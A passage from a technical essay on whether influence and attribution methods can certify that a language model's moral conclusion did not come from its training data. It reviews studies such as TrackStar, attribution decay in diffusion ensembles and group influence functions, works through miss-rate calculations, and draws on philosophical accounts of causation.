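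Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general procedure rather than looking up stored answers. If so, the low score of a document stating that 7 − 4 = 3 is correct, not a miss. In a fine-tuning experiment that supports the scores, removing high-ranked documents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But they could not retrain the large models without the low-ranked documents that contained answers, so their explanation is the more likely one but is not established.

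The conclusion about the lottery could resemble either kind of question. If the model learned the opinion "losers deserve an apology" directly from a document, that document should rank highly, as the answer to a factual question sometimes does. If the model applied a general principle about the obligations that remain after a justified act, the important documents might never mention a lottery. An auditor who searched the top 500 documents only for the conclusion would then find nothing, even if the scores were accurate.

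### Keyword search and influence find different documents

In 2022, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared gradient methods with simpler searches in *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not know, so they knew where the knowledge had come from. BM25, one of the simpler searches, found the right sentences more often than both an early gradient method and a comparison of embeddings.

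Early tests of this type were easy because each search covered only about 300 wrong candidates. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* expanded the search to 19.6 million sentences. It scored methods by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 on the small task and 0.001 on the large one. A low miss rate among a few hundred candidates therefore doesn't show how well a method would perform on a corpus of billions.

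The same researchers developed TrackStar to work at that scale. It corrects each gradient for the typical size of its components, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers and rescales it to a fixed length. It also reduces the weight of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of the question. They tested it on 5,415 facts, searching both the Wikipedia sentences and the model's full training data. For each search, they counted how often the top ten passages included one that supported the fact. They also ran a tail-patch test, which measures how much one more training step on each of the ten passages raises the probability of the answer.

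| Passages searched | Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Training data | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Training data | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but much worse at finding text that makes the model more likely to repeat it. Even the Wikipedia sentences that the dataset lists as stating each fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, less than the passages TrackStar chose did.

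The researchers treat this as a real difference between support and influence. They have a good case, because a passage can strengthen an answer without stating it, for example by making a city's name more familiar. But the extra training step measures what a passage adds to a finished model, and a passage that already taught the model the fact may have nothing left to add. They suggest this as one reason supporting passages became less common in TrackStar's top ten for the most frequent facts, those whose names occur together in at least 10,000 passages. If so, the method has particular trouble identifying sources of the ideas that a corpus repeats most often, and those are the ideas an auditor would least want to mistake for the model's own.

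An auditor who wants to rule out documents that state the conclusion should therefore run a text search as well as an influence method. But 84.5% is too high to expect for moral claims. Facts usually contain a distinctive name that a keyword search can find easily, whereas someone can argue for the apology in ordinary words that occur in millions of documents.

### When the methods disagree

Methods other than keyword search and TrackStar also disagree with each other. In their comparison of 12 methods, Schoenegger and Roth scored 1,000 random fine-tuning documents for each combination of model and task. They found that rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had a negligible correlation. So, on average, did the plain gradient comparison and the influence function, which differ only in that the second corrects for curvature.

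They added a more forgiving test of whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method will rank higher. Within a family of related methods, accuracy was consistently above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Between families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. Even the results within families offer an auditor limited reassurance, because the test fits a new weight for each query and allows it to be negative, so two methods that put the documents in opposite orders would pass.

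Schoenegger and Roth see an opportunity here, since combining different methods may give a fuller picture of influence. This could reduce the miss rate. If two methods each miss half of the sources independently, both will miss a given source only a quarter of the time. But low agreement does not show that the misses are independent. Both methods might miss the same essay because it expresses the idea in unusual words, and disagree only about documents that had no effect. Or one method might produce almost nothing but noise, so adding it would not reduce the misses. Only tests with known sources can distinguish these possibilities.

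Disagreement between methods also makes it easier to get a convenient answer. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that fits the claim they want to make, even after other methods had contradicted it. Someone who wants a certificate would look for low scores, and with 12 weakly related methods, there is a good chance that one gives low scores to any particular set of documents. A certificate should therefore report every method the auditor tried.

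### Moral and social answers

Two studies trace answers that are closer to the apology than answers about grammar or capital cities. In one, the OLMoTrace study, Farid and colleagues counted the matching passages and looked at where they came from. For English answers, more than 90% of the matching documents came from one large web crawl, and 96.4% came from pretraining data. For Russian answers, only 18% came from that crawl, and later training stages supplied a much larger share.

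This is useful evidence about where wording like the model's occurs, but poor evidence about where its moral judgments come from, because a large web crawl will contain many matches simply because of its size. Farid and colleagues point out that later training data contain many step-by-step explanations, so a match there may reflect how the model expresses its reasoning rather than where it acquired the moral idea. The study also had no answers with known sources, so it cannot provide a miss rate.

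In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar, which does take the model into account. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and sorted its training documents by topic and format into 576 groups, such as question-and-answer forum posts about social life. They scored up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.7 million in total. They compared only the group averages because they considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret.

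They did this for four multiple-choice tests. One of them, SocialIQA, asks commonsense questions about everyday social situations, and the others cover science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. The pattern of influence for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with the patterns for the other tests, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Texts about literature and social life tended to help with SocialIQA, while technical documentation helped with the other three.

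The group with the highest average score for SocialIQA was customer-support text on literary topics, which often addresses the reader directly. This may be relevant to the lottery case, since customer-service writing is full of apologies. But the full corpus has only about 34,000 such documents among the 1.1 billion that the researchers sorted, or roughly 0.003%. They sampled the groups equally to make them comparable, so a high average measures how much a typical document in the group matters, not how much the model learned from the group as a whole.

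To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained the finished model further to make it unlearn selected documents. They compared the drop in accuracy after unlearning the highest-scoring documents in a topic with the drop after unlearning random documents in the same topic. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median difference over 72 comparisons for each test. On SocialIQA, unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered accuracy by 1.60 percentage points more than unlearning random ones. The difference was 0.20 points for science knowledge and 0.17 for social-science knowledge, and the latter was not statistically significant. For science reasoning, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

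For social reasoning, then, the high scores do contain some information about what the model relies on. The study also has limits that matter to an auditor:

- SocialIQA mostly concerns what people are likely to feel or do, while the apology is a claim about what someone ought to do. Matlin and colleagues found that the contrast between social and technical tests held for a wider set of questions, including moral ones, but the unlearning results are for the original four tests.
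- Making a finished model forget a document differs from never training it on the document.
- The researchers unlearned high-scoring and random documents, but not low-scoring ones. If some low-scoring documents were important, this experiment would not have revealed it.

### How much an empty search is worth

An auditor who searches for a source of the apology and finds none can repeat the calculation made earlier for DataDignity, with other miss rates and starting odds. Let p be the probability, before the search, that there is a source, and let m be the probability that the search misses it. If there is no source, assume that the search always comes back empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability of no source after an empty search is

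$$P(\text{no source} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p\,m}$$

If the auditor starts with even odds, p is 0.5. The results on factual questions in the study by Ruis and colleagues suggest a miss rate between 45% and 70%. The probability that there is no source then rises from 50% to 1/1.45, or about 69%, at the lower miss rate, and to 1/1.70, or about 59%, at the higher one. Both probabilities are far too low to support a certificate.

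| Miss rate | No source, starting from 50% | No source, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 69% |
| 45% | 69% | 20% |
| 70% | 59% | 14% |
| 93% | 52% | 11% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic, because an auditor could reasonably think it 90% likely that a corpus of several trillion tokens contains a text that taught the model its view. Even a miss rate of 5% would then leave a 31% chance that a source exists.

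The 45% and 70% figures are uncertain because each comes from only 40 questions. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 31% to 60% for the smaller model and 55% to 82% for the larger one. So if a source was as likely as not before the search, and the search found nothing, the probability that no source exists could be between 55% and 76%.

A larger problem is that the auditor has borrowed the miss rate from factual questions. The year a library opened is easy to recognise in a document, but the source of a moral view may be an argument, a story or a habit of speech. A human reader could fail to recognise the right document in the top 500, which would add to the miss rate. If documents stating a moral conclusion rank as low as those stating the answers to mathematical questions did, the miss rate would be about 93% with the smaller model, as in the last row of the table, and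 an empty search would be very weak evidence that no such document exists. The low scores might be correct if the model relied on a general principle instead of these documents, but the auditor would then have to look for the source of the principle and would need a miss rate for that search too.

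## Testing groups when influence is spread over many documents

When a model can learn the same conclusion from many documents, as it could from the two copies of the blog comment, even a perfectly accurate method can give each document a score close to zero. An auditor who adds up the scores, or looks only for high ones, would then wrongly certify that the model did not learn the conclusion from its data.

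### Forty documents that each might have been enough

Suppose 40 documents in the corpus argue that the losers of a fair lottery deserve an apology. Each one gives the model a 20% chance of learning this conclusion, independently of the others. The model fails to learn it only if all 40 documents fail to teach it, so the probability of learning it is

$$1 - 0.8^{40} \approx 0.9999$$

Removing one document lowers this probability by 0.2 × 0.8³⁹, or about 0.00003. The 40 single effects add up to about 0.0013, but removing all 40 documents lowers the probability by 0.9999, about 750 times as much.

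No realistic experiment could detect the effect of one of these documents. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 2.1 million training runs with the document and as many without it. Ten runs could be enough to detect the effect of the whole set. The model might reach the conclusion in all five runs with the documents and in none of the five without them. A split that complete would occur less than 1% of the time if the documents had no effect.

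Removing most of the documents is not much better than removing one:

| Documents removed | Documents left | Probability of learning the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 39 | 99.98% |
| 20 | 20 | 98.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 89.3% |
| 35 | 5 | 67.2% |
| 39 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

Misses therefore matter more here than in a search for a single source. With a miss rate of 45%, the lower of the two rough figures from Ruis and colleagues' factual questions, the auditor would find 22 of the 40 documents. A model retrained without those 22 would still learn the conclusion 98% of the time. The auditor would see that the model still reached the conclusion and might decide that it had never needed such documents.

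### Why single scores do not add up

For whole-set removal, the auditor needs the group effect, the change in the query when all of S is missing from training:

$$G(S) = q(D \setminus S) - q(D)$$

The usual estimate of G(S) is the sum of the single scores. For the 40 documents, this sum is far too small because the documents are redundant. It can also be too large if documents work only in combination. Suppose the model learns from an essay that a justified act can leave an obligation, and from an advice column that people meet such obligations by apologising. The margin for the apology is 1.2 with both documents and 0.2 if either or both are removed. Each single effect is −1.0, so the sum is −2.0, but the group effect is only −1.0.

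An underestimate is worse than an overestimate, because it could lead the auditor to issue a false certificate rather than withhold a justified one.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, try to correct the sum by adding a term for each pair of documents. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ), so that removing document zᵢ moves the parameters by about uᵢ/n, and let u_S be the sum of these vectors over the group. An ordinary influence function treats the query as a straight line along this movement. Heo and colleagues also include the query's curvature:

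$$\Delta q(S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla q(\theta)^{\top}u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_q\,u_S$$

Here H_q is the matrix of the query's second derivatives. The first term is the usual sum of single scores. The second can be written out pair by pair:

$$u_S^{\top}H_q\,u_S = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} u_i^{\top}H_q\,u_j$$

If the query is a loss that curves upwards in every direction, a pair's term is positive when the two documents move the parameters in similar directions and negative when they move them in opposite directions. Removing many similar helpful texts therefore raises the loss by more than their individual scores predict. For a group of near-copies, the sum of the individual scores grows in proportion to the number of documents, while the sum of the pair terms grows with the square of that number.

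The mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 illustrates this correction and its limits. Suppose the query is the squared distance between the mean and 10. The mean is 10, so the query is at its minimum and every number has a first-order score of zero. Removing 2 and 4 together moves the mean to 14.67 and raises the query to 21.8. The influence function estimates that the two removals move the mean by 1.6 and 1.2, so the corrected estimate is (1.6 + 1.2)² = 7.84. This is much better than zero but only about a third of the true change, because the influence function underestimates how far the mean moves. If the query is the mean itself, it has no curvature, so the correction has no effect.

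An older method includes the curvature of the parameters' movement instead. Heo and colleagues found it unstable for neural networks, and adding it to their own formula either made little difference or made the results substantially worse.

They tested their formula on six combinations of dataset and small model. The datasets included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and measurements of concrete. For each combination, they formed 50 groups by picking a training example at random and adding the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Most groups had 400 members, but those for the small concrete dataset had 100. They then retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the change in its average loss on test data. The corrected formula had the highest rank correlation with these changes in all six cases. Its correlation was up to 0.67 higher than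 that of the plain sum, which was close to zero in the plain sum's worst cases.

These are the right groups to test, since sums do worst on similar examples. But an average over a test set may be easier to predict than one answer. Another difficulty is that the apology margin is the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A positive pair term therefore need not mean that two documents are redundant.

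In their language-model experiment, Heo and colleagues added data instead of removing it. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The average test score was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the highest single scores, 63.0 when they chose at random and 66.9 when they used the pair terms. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 19.4 with the highest-scoring examples and 46.8 with random ones. Examples with high single scores tend to resemble one another, so a set of them can be less useful than a random set. The experiment shows that interactions between examples matter in language models, but it doesn't measure how well the formula predicts the effect of removing a group from a language model's training data.

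### Finding the right group

The auditor must name a group before applying the formula. There are about 10³¹² ways to choose 40 documents from a billion, so testing every group is impossible. Heo and colleagues call the exact search intractable even with their estimated effects. They build a group one example at a time, each time adding the example that most improves the estimate, and acknowledge that this method is not guaranteed to find the best group.

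A search that removes documents one at a time would have particular trouble finding the 40 documents. The first removal would change the probability by 0.00003, which is indistinguishable from noise, so the auditor has no reason to start with any of them. The twentieth removal would change it by 0.0023 and the last by 0.2, so the effects become easy to see only after the auditor has removed most of the group.

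Researchers often choose the highest-scoring documents as the group to test. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) describes tests on language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, in which researchers removed the highest-scoring few percent of the fine-tuning data and retrained. It also notes that each item contributes less as the dataset grows. This is a reason to remove items together, but also to distrust groups chosen by individual scores, since 40 redundant documents might all rank far from the top.

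The alternative is to define groups by subject before looking at any scores. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It divides the training images into groups, such as object classes or artistic styles. For each group, it trains the finished model a little further to make it forget that group, rather than retraining a model without it, then compares how well the original and altered models account for a generated image.

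For ten object classes, the method picked the same most influential class as full retraining for 72.7% of generated images. For 16 artistic styles, it picked the same style for 45.6% of images. The object-class test took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. The results are useful for finding the main influence on an image, which was Murata and colleagues' goal. To issue a certificate, however, an auditor has to be right about a group with a low score. The results are less encouraging for such groups, since the rank correlation across all groups was only 0.27 for classes and 0.24 for styles.

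The method also trains the altered model to keep its old predictions for the remaining images. This prevents general damage, but it could preserve part of what the model learned about those images from the forgotten group. Murata and colleagues require groups that don't overlap and leave overlapping ones to future work. Groups of moral writing would often overlap, since an essay on the guilt of doctors who ration ventilators, for example, belongs under both moral residue and medical rationing.

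### Image models with removable parts

Zheng Dai and David Gifford's 2024 preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, describes a way to remove the influence of any single source from an image model exactly, without retraining. They extended the work in a journal article, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026).

A diffusion ensemble is a large model made of many smaller diffusion models. Each member trains separately on a different part of the data, usually about half of it. At every step of generating an image, the ensemble averages its members' predictions. To remove a training image, the researchers switch off every member that trained on it. The remaining members were not trained on the image, so the result involves no approximation.

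Switching off members must not remove any other image completely. To ensure this, each image gets a code of 0s and 1s, with one digit per member, and a member trains on the image if its digit is 1. All codes are different but contain the same number of 1s. With four members and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes:

$$1100,\quad 1010,\quad 1001,\quad 0110,\quad 0101,\quad 0011$$

Removing the image with code 1100 means switching off the first two members. Each of the other five codes has a 1 in the third or fourth place, so each of the other images still has at least one remaining member that trained on it. The number of codes grows quickly with the number of members. Most ensembles in the preprint had 22 members, which allows 705,432 codes.

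Dai and Gifford then generate an image y, remove one unit of training data, and generate the image again from the same noise and the same prompt. A unit can be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. They repeat this for every unit. If y₋ᵢ is the image that the ensemble produces without unit i, and d measures the distance between two images, the counterfactual radius of y is

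$$R(y) = \max_i\, d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

A small radius means that no single unit made much difference. The largest distance suits an auditor better than the average, because one influential source is enough to make the radius large.

### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including digits, clothing, faces and paintings. They generated 25 to 100 images with each ensemble and calculated the average radius. The radius shrank roughly as a negative power of the training set's size, which they call attribution decay. The fitted curve explained 85% of the variation in the radius when they compared pixels and 59% when they used an embedding model to compare the images' content. The radius shrank whether a unit was an image, a person or an artist.

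One ensemble, trained on 1,336 artworks, produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting that may be by Robert Campin. Without Campin's works, the ensemble produced a significantly different image. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left that image largely unchanged.

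The researchers checked several other explanations for the decay:

- The ensemble design might cause it. They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits: two on the full sets and one for each possible removal of a single digit. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
- One image is a smaller share of a larger training set. They divided the digits at random into 96 units and removed about 1% of the data each time, whatever the total. The radius still shrank as the number of images rose from 256 to 8,192.
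- Models trained on small sets had usually seen each image more often. The decay remained when they fixed the number of passes through the data.

In most experiments the radius was small but not zero, because tiny numerical changes almost always alter an image slightly. To look for exact zeros, Dai and Gifford used images of digits with only black and white pixels, randomly divided into 190 units. Of 3,731 generated images, 14 (0.4%) had a radius of zero, meaning that removing any one unit left every pixel the same. Dai and Gifford call such images unattributable. They were rare, but they show that a model can produce something that depends on its training data as a whole and not on any single unit.

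Attribution decay probably has the same explanation as the result in the invented case of 40 documents. Dai and Gifford conjecture that training data contain the important features many times over, so other data can replace whatever is missing. Attribution also decays in the invented case as the set grows. Removing one document lowers the probability by 0.027 when there are ten documents but by only 0.00003 when there are 40, although the effect of removing the whole set grows from 0.89 to 0.9999.

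### Which removals they tested

The result concerns removing one unit at a time. The preprint lists as a limitation that it does not consider removing several sources together, and the journal article says that its findings do not rule out attribution to larger sets. The design makes larger sets difficult to test. If half of the 22 members trained on each image, removing two images would leave about five or six members on average, and removing five would leave fewer than one. To test a larger group, the researchers must define it as a single unit before training, as they did with people and artists.

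The 96 random units are also groups, with about 85 images each in the largest set. But removing a random 1% of the digits removes only about 1% of the sevens, and the model can learn to draw a seven from the rest. Similarly, an auditor who removed a random 1% of a corpus would leave about 99% of the writing on apology.

A separate test in the preprint treated each of the ten classes of digit or clothing as one unit. Removing a class from the ensembles made them produce fewer images of it, and the drop was comparable to the one in models retrained without that class. (The exception was pullovers, which seemed to become more common after retraining without them, probably because the program that sorted the images confused them with shirts and dresses.) So this kind of model depends on the sevens as a group, even though it doesn't need any particular one.

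Dai and Gifford note that commercial image models trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. Attribution decay holds only on average, so it can't show that a particular output has no single source.

Nobody has repeated these experiments with language models, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the question as open. Dai and Gifford expect attribution decay in other kinds of model, because redundancy is a property of the data, not the model. Internet text is repetitive, but if redundancy is the cause, the decay depends on how many documents teach a particular idea, and corpus size is only a rough guide to that number. An idea that appears in one blog comment could remain traceable in a corpus of any size.

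The nearest evidence on text comes from much simpler models. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They measured how much adding one review improved the classifier, for 1,000 different reviews and for training sets of 100 to 1,000. On average, the contribution of a review z to a training set of size k followed

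$$\psi_k(z) \approx \frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}}$$

where c and α differ from one review to another. The formula fitted the averages closely, and it also worked for images and for data from a physics experiment. The exponent α was often between 1 and 1.5. If it is 1.25, a training set ten times larger makes each contribution about 18 times smaller. There are ten times as many contributions to add up, but their total still falls by almost half. Even a complete list of single effects would then account for less and less of what the model had learned.

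Covert and colleagues measured effects on overall performance, not on one answer, and we can't extrapolate from 1,000 reviews to billions of documents with much confidence. Still, they found that α varies. Some items lose their influence much faster than others as the data grow, so an auditor cannot assume one rate of decay for a whole corpus.

A small effect is also different from no effect. With a very large number of training runs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues could measure and predict the effects of removing single examples from the concrete data used to train a small network.

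### Regret, fairness and apology

In the lottery case, the corpus might contain hundreds of texts each on regret after a justified choice, fairness in sharing scarce goods, and everyday apology. Removing any one of these texts would probably not change the model's answer. Single-document scores would therefore be low whether or not the model learned its conclusion from these texts.

Testing one theme at a time may not be enough either, because whole themes can be redundant. Suppose the auditor retrains the model without each combination of themes and gets these invented margins for the apology:

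| Themes removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Regret | 1.1 |
| Fairness | 1.1 |
| Apology | 0.9 |
| Regret and fairness | 1.0 |
| Fairness and apology | 0.7 |
| Regret and apology | −0.3 |
| All three | −0.4 |

Removing any one theme leaves a clear preference for the apology, and the three separate effects on the margin add up to only −0.5. Removing all three together lowers the margin by 1.6 and reverses the preference. The model can reach its conclusion from either the writing on regret or the writing on apology, so the preference reverses only when both are removed.

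With three themes, the auditor needs seven retrained models, one for each combination of themes. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this would cost about $19 million, even with one run per model. Ten themes would require 1,023 models and cost about $2.8 billion. Estimating the effects without retraining would take far less computation, but the available methods are least reliable for large groups of similar documents.

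A theme can also appear unimportant because its texts have opposite effects. Some texts on fairness argue that a fair lottery wrongs nobody and leaves nothing to apologise for, while others stress what society owes to people who miss out. If the first group lowers the margin by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.6, removing the whole theme leaves the margin unchanged. The auditor would have to test the two groups separately to discover that the second had supported the conclusion.

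Some texts fit none of the themes, such as a sea story in which the captain begs forgiveness of the sailor who drew the short straw. If 39 of 40 sources fall under the chosen themes and this story is the fortieth, it still gives the model a 20% chance of learning the conclusion. The auditor could widen the group to include every story of this kind, but a group can be too wide to be informative. Dai and Gifford observe that anyone can attribute every output correctly by treating the entire training set as one unit. Long before the group grew that large, the auditor would have removed every text in which anybody apologises. The model would then no longer know what an apology is, so it would lose its preference for one wherever that preference came from.

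## Judging whether low influence means the conclusion is new

Suppose the auditor's scores are perfect. They match the results of retraining exactly, and no document in the corpus changes the model's preference for the apology by more than ε. It is tempting to infer that the model worked out the conclusion for itself:

1. No document has a high influence on the conclusion.
2. If the model had learned the conclusion from its training data, at least one document would have a high influence on it.
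3. So the model did not learn the conclusion from its training data.

The third statement follows from the first two. Perfect scores would settle whether the first is true, but the second would still be doubtful.

One way to test the second premise is to apply it to something a language model must have learned, such as that the past tense of "walk" is "walked". The model starts with random weights, so it picked this up from text. But so many documents contain "walked" that removing any one of them would make no noticeable difference. The second premise would therefore wrongly imply that the model did not learn the past tense from its data.

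The premise is more plausible for unusual ideas. Few people write about apologies to lottery losers, so one document might be the only source and get a high score. But the auditor would have to know that the idea is rare in the corpus, and low scores cannot establish that. Suppose that before the audit there is a 60% chance that several documents were each enough to teach the conclusion, a 20% chance that exactly one document taught it, and a 20% chance that none did. Finding no high score rules out the single document. The other two explanations would both produce low scores, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1 and their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%. The audit therefore raises the probability that the model didn't learn the conclusion by 5 percentage points, and the probability that it learned it from several documents by 15.

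### The case for the inference

Zheng Dai and David Gifford, who discovered attribution decay in image models, offer the best case for the inference. Dai told MIT that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, that piece did not affect the output, so it makes little sense to attribute the output to it. If the same holds for every other piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. Dai and Gifford accordingly define an unattributable image as one that removing any one piece of data would not change.

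The definition has advantages over asking which training images look similar. It doesn't depend on anyone's visual judgment, and it stops artists from claiming every image that resembles their work. David Gifford goes further and calls the models creative, saying they make "brand new outputs".

Zheng Dai argues only about each piece of data separately, saying that the output does not belong to "any one of them". Gifford's remark seems to be about all the pieces together. A candidate who wins an election by 1,000 votes would still have won if any one voter had stayed home, but not if every voter had. Zheng Dai accepts the equivalent point about images. He told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew every artwork.

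He also discussed a hypothetical case in which a developer removes all of David Hockney's work from the training data. The model might still produce something like Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*, because parodies and glimpses of the painting would remain. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) makes a similar point about Picasso. The Hockney-like image would pass the removal test for Hockney's own paintings, but few people would call it new, because his painting influenced the model through the parodies.

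The same could happen with moral ideas. A philosopher's essay on moral residue may have shaped decades of articles, lectures and forum arguments, and retraining a model without the essay would still leave all of those in its training data. Retraining can show what depends on a document being in the corpus, but not what people would have written if the philosopher had never had the idea.

Dai and Gifford also suggest generating images until one barely changes whichever source is removed from the training data, which guarantees an unattributable image. If redundancy in the training data causes attribution decay, as they conjecture, this procedure probably favours the most commonplace images, since those have the most replacements for any missing source. They add that removing duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute. An auditor who treats low influence as newness could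 then call an idea new while the corpus contains duplicates, but call the same idea learned once they are removed.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, takes the study as a sign that attribution will fail for the models that matter. If it worked, he says, we could use it to tell whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. His reading fits the evidence better than Gifford's, because a test that gives the same result for copying and coincidence cannot be evidence of coincidence.

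### Causes that make no difference

For their test, Dai and Gifford cite *Causation* (Lewis, 1973), by the philosopher David Lewis. In this paper, an event e depends causally on an event c if e would not have happened without c. Lewis holds that such dependence is enough to make c a cause, but he explicitly denies that it is necessary. His theory therefore supports treating a change after data is removed as a sign that the data was a source, but it doesn't support treating the lack of a change as a sign that there was no source.

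His reason is a type of case he calls preemption, in which a backup would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not. Suppose a model reads an essay early in training and learns from it that a justified act can leave an obligation. Later it reads a second essay with the same idea, which it already predicts well, so it learns almost nothing. Without the first essay, the model would have learned the idea from the second. Its conclusion therefore doesn't depend on either essay alone, even though it learned the idea from the first.

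Lewis originally looked for a chain of dependence. If d depends on c, and e depends on d, then c is a cause of e even if e would have happened without c. This works when something cuts the backup off early enough. It fails for the two essays, because a model that lacked the idea just before the second essay would have learned it there. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis calls such cases late preemption and suggests a looser relation, quasi-dependence. A process counts as causal if most processes just like it, in other surroundings but under the same laws, would show ordinary dependence. In most corpora without the second essay, the conclusion would depend on the first, so the first essay counts as a cause.

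Instead of removing only the essay, the auditor could remove all similar texts, then train one model with the essay and one without it to see whether the essay alone is enough to teach the conclusion. A positive result would show that the essay can teach the conclusion, but not that it did so in the original run, since the second essay would pass the same test. To separate the two essays' effects, the auditor would need records of how much each one changed the model when the model trained on it.

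Other cases have no such asymmetry. Suppose eight members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any seven of the bullets would have killed him. Removing any one shot would not have saved him, yet the squad obviously killed him. In 1973 Lewis set these cases aside because he had no firm opinion about whether each shot was a cause. In the *Postscripts* he points out that even if the separate shots are not causes, the larger event they make up is a cause, because the prisoner would have lived without it.

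This is the best defence of the counterfactual view. Overdetermination doesn't refute the idea that causes make a difference, provided that one removes the right thing, which for an auditor is the whole group of documents that could each have taught the conclusion.

Lewis rejects another defence, which holds that each soldier caused the exact death that occurred because seven bullets would have caused a very slightly different one. By that reasoning, a ninth soldier who refused to shoot also caused the death, since nine bullets would have made a slight difference too. An audit faces the same difficulty, so no choice of the threshold ε makes removing one document at a time a reliable test of learning. If ε is close to zero, nearly every document counts as a source, because training on almost anything slightly changes the probability of the apology. If ε is larger, 40 documents that together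 taught the conclusion may all fall below it.

Lewis kept revising his theory, and in *Causation as Influence* (2004) he said that the simplest counterfactual account obviously fails when an effect has redundant causes.

### Dependence and production

Ned Hall argues in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that no single account of causation will work because the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. An event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event produces another if it helps bring it about through a continuous series of steps. Each bullet from the firing squad may help produce the death, though the death does not depend on any one of them.

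Dependence can also occur without production. Hall discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The rain did not produce the June fire, but the fire depends on it, because without the rain the forest would already have burned down.

Which relation matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A philosopher who wants credit for an idea cares about production. If the model got the idea from her essay, her claim holds even if another essay would have supplied it. Someone who wants the model's agreement to count as independent evidence cares about dependence, so whole-set removal remains the right test for a certificate.

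Not all philosophers divide causation as Hall does. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, argues that philosophers debating overdetermination confuse a broad notion of cause with a narrower one that reflects what people find relevant. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys six types of theory and concludes that none gives a complete analysis, though some help distinguish useful concepts such as total cause and contributing cause. An auditor has to state which relation the certificate is about, but doesn't have to settle this debate.

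### Learning what no document states

An auditor who removes groups of texts still has to choose which texts to group. The obvious group is direct evidence, which here means every text that says the losers of a fair lottery deserve an apology. But the facts that models still reproduced after their sources were removed suggest that a model can also learn from indirect evidence, which helps it reach the conclusion without stating it.

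Grammar provides the clearest evidence that this happens, because researchers can write rules to identify the sentences that contain a given pattern. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues removed those sentences and trained new models on the rest. This generally had only modest effects on how well the models handled the pattern. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024), Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual construction, such as "a beautiful five days", from the training data. Their models still partly learned it, apparently with help from related phrases such as "a few days".

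These experiments show that indirect evidence exists, but they can identify it only if the researchers guess in advance what it might be. Dai and colleagues (led by William Dai, a different researcher from Zheng Dai) used influence scores to find it instead. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. The experiment had four steps:

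1. Rank every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones.
2. Set aside the sentences that contain the pattern, and take the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remain, about 2.5% of the corpus.
3. Retrain the model without those 60,000 sentences, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data.
4. Compare its accuracy on new test sentences with that of a model that lost 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

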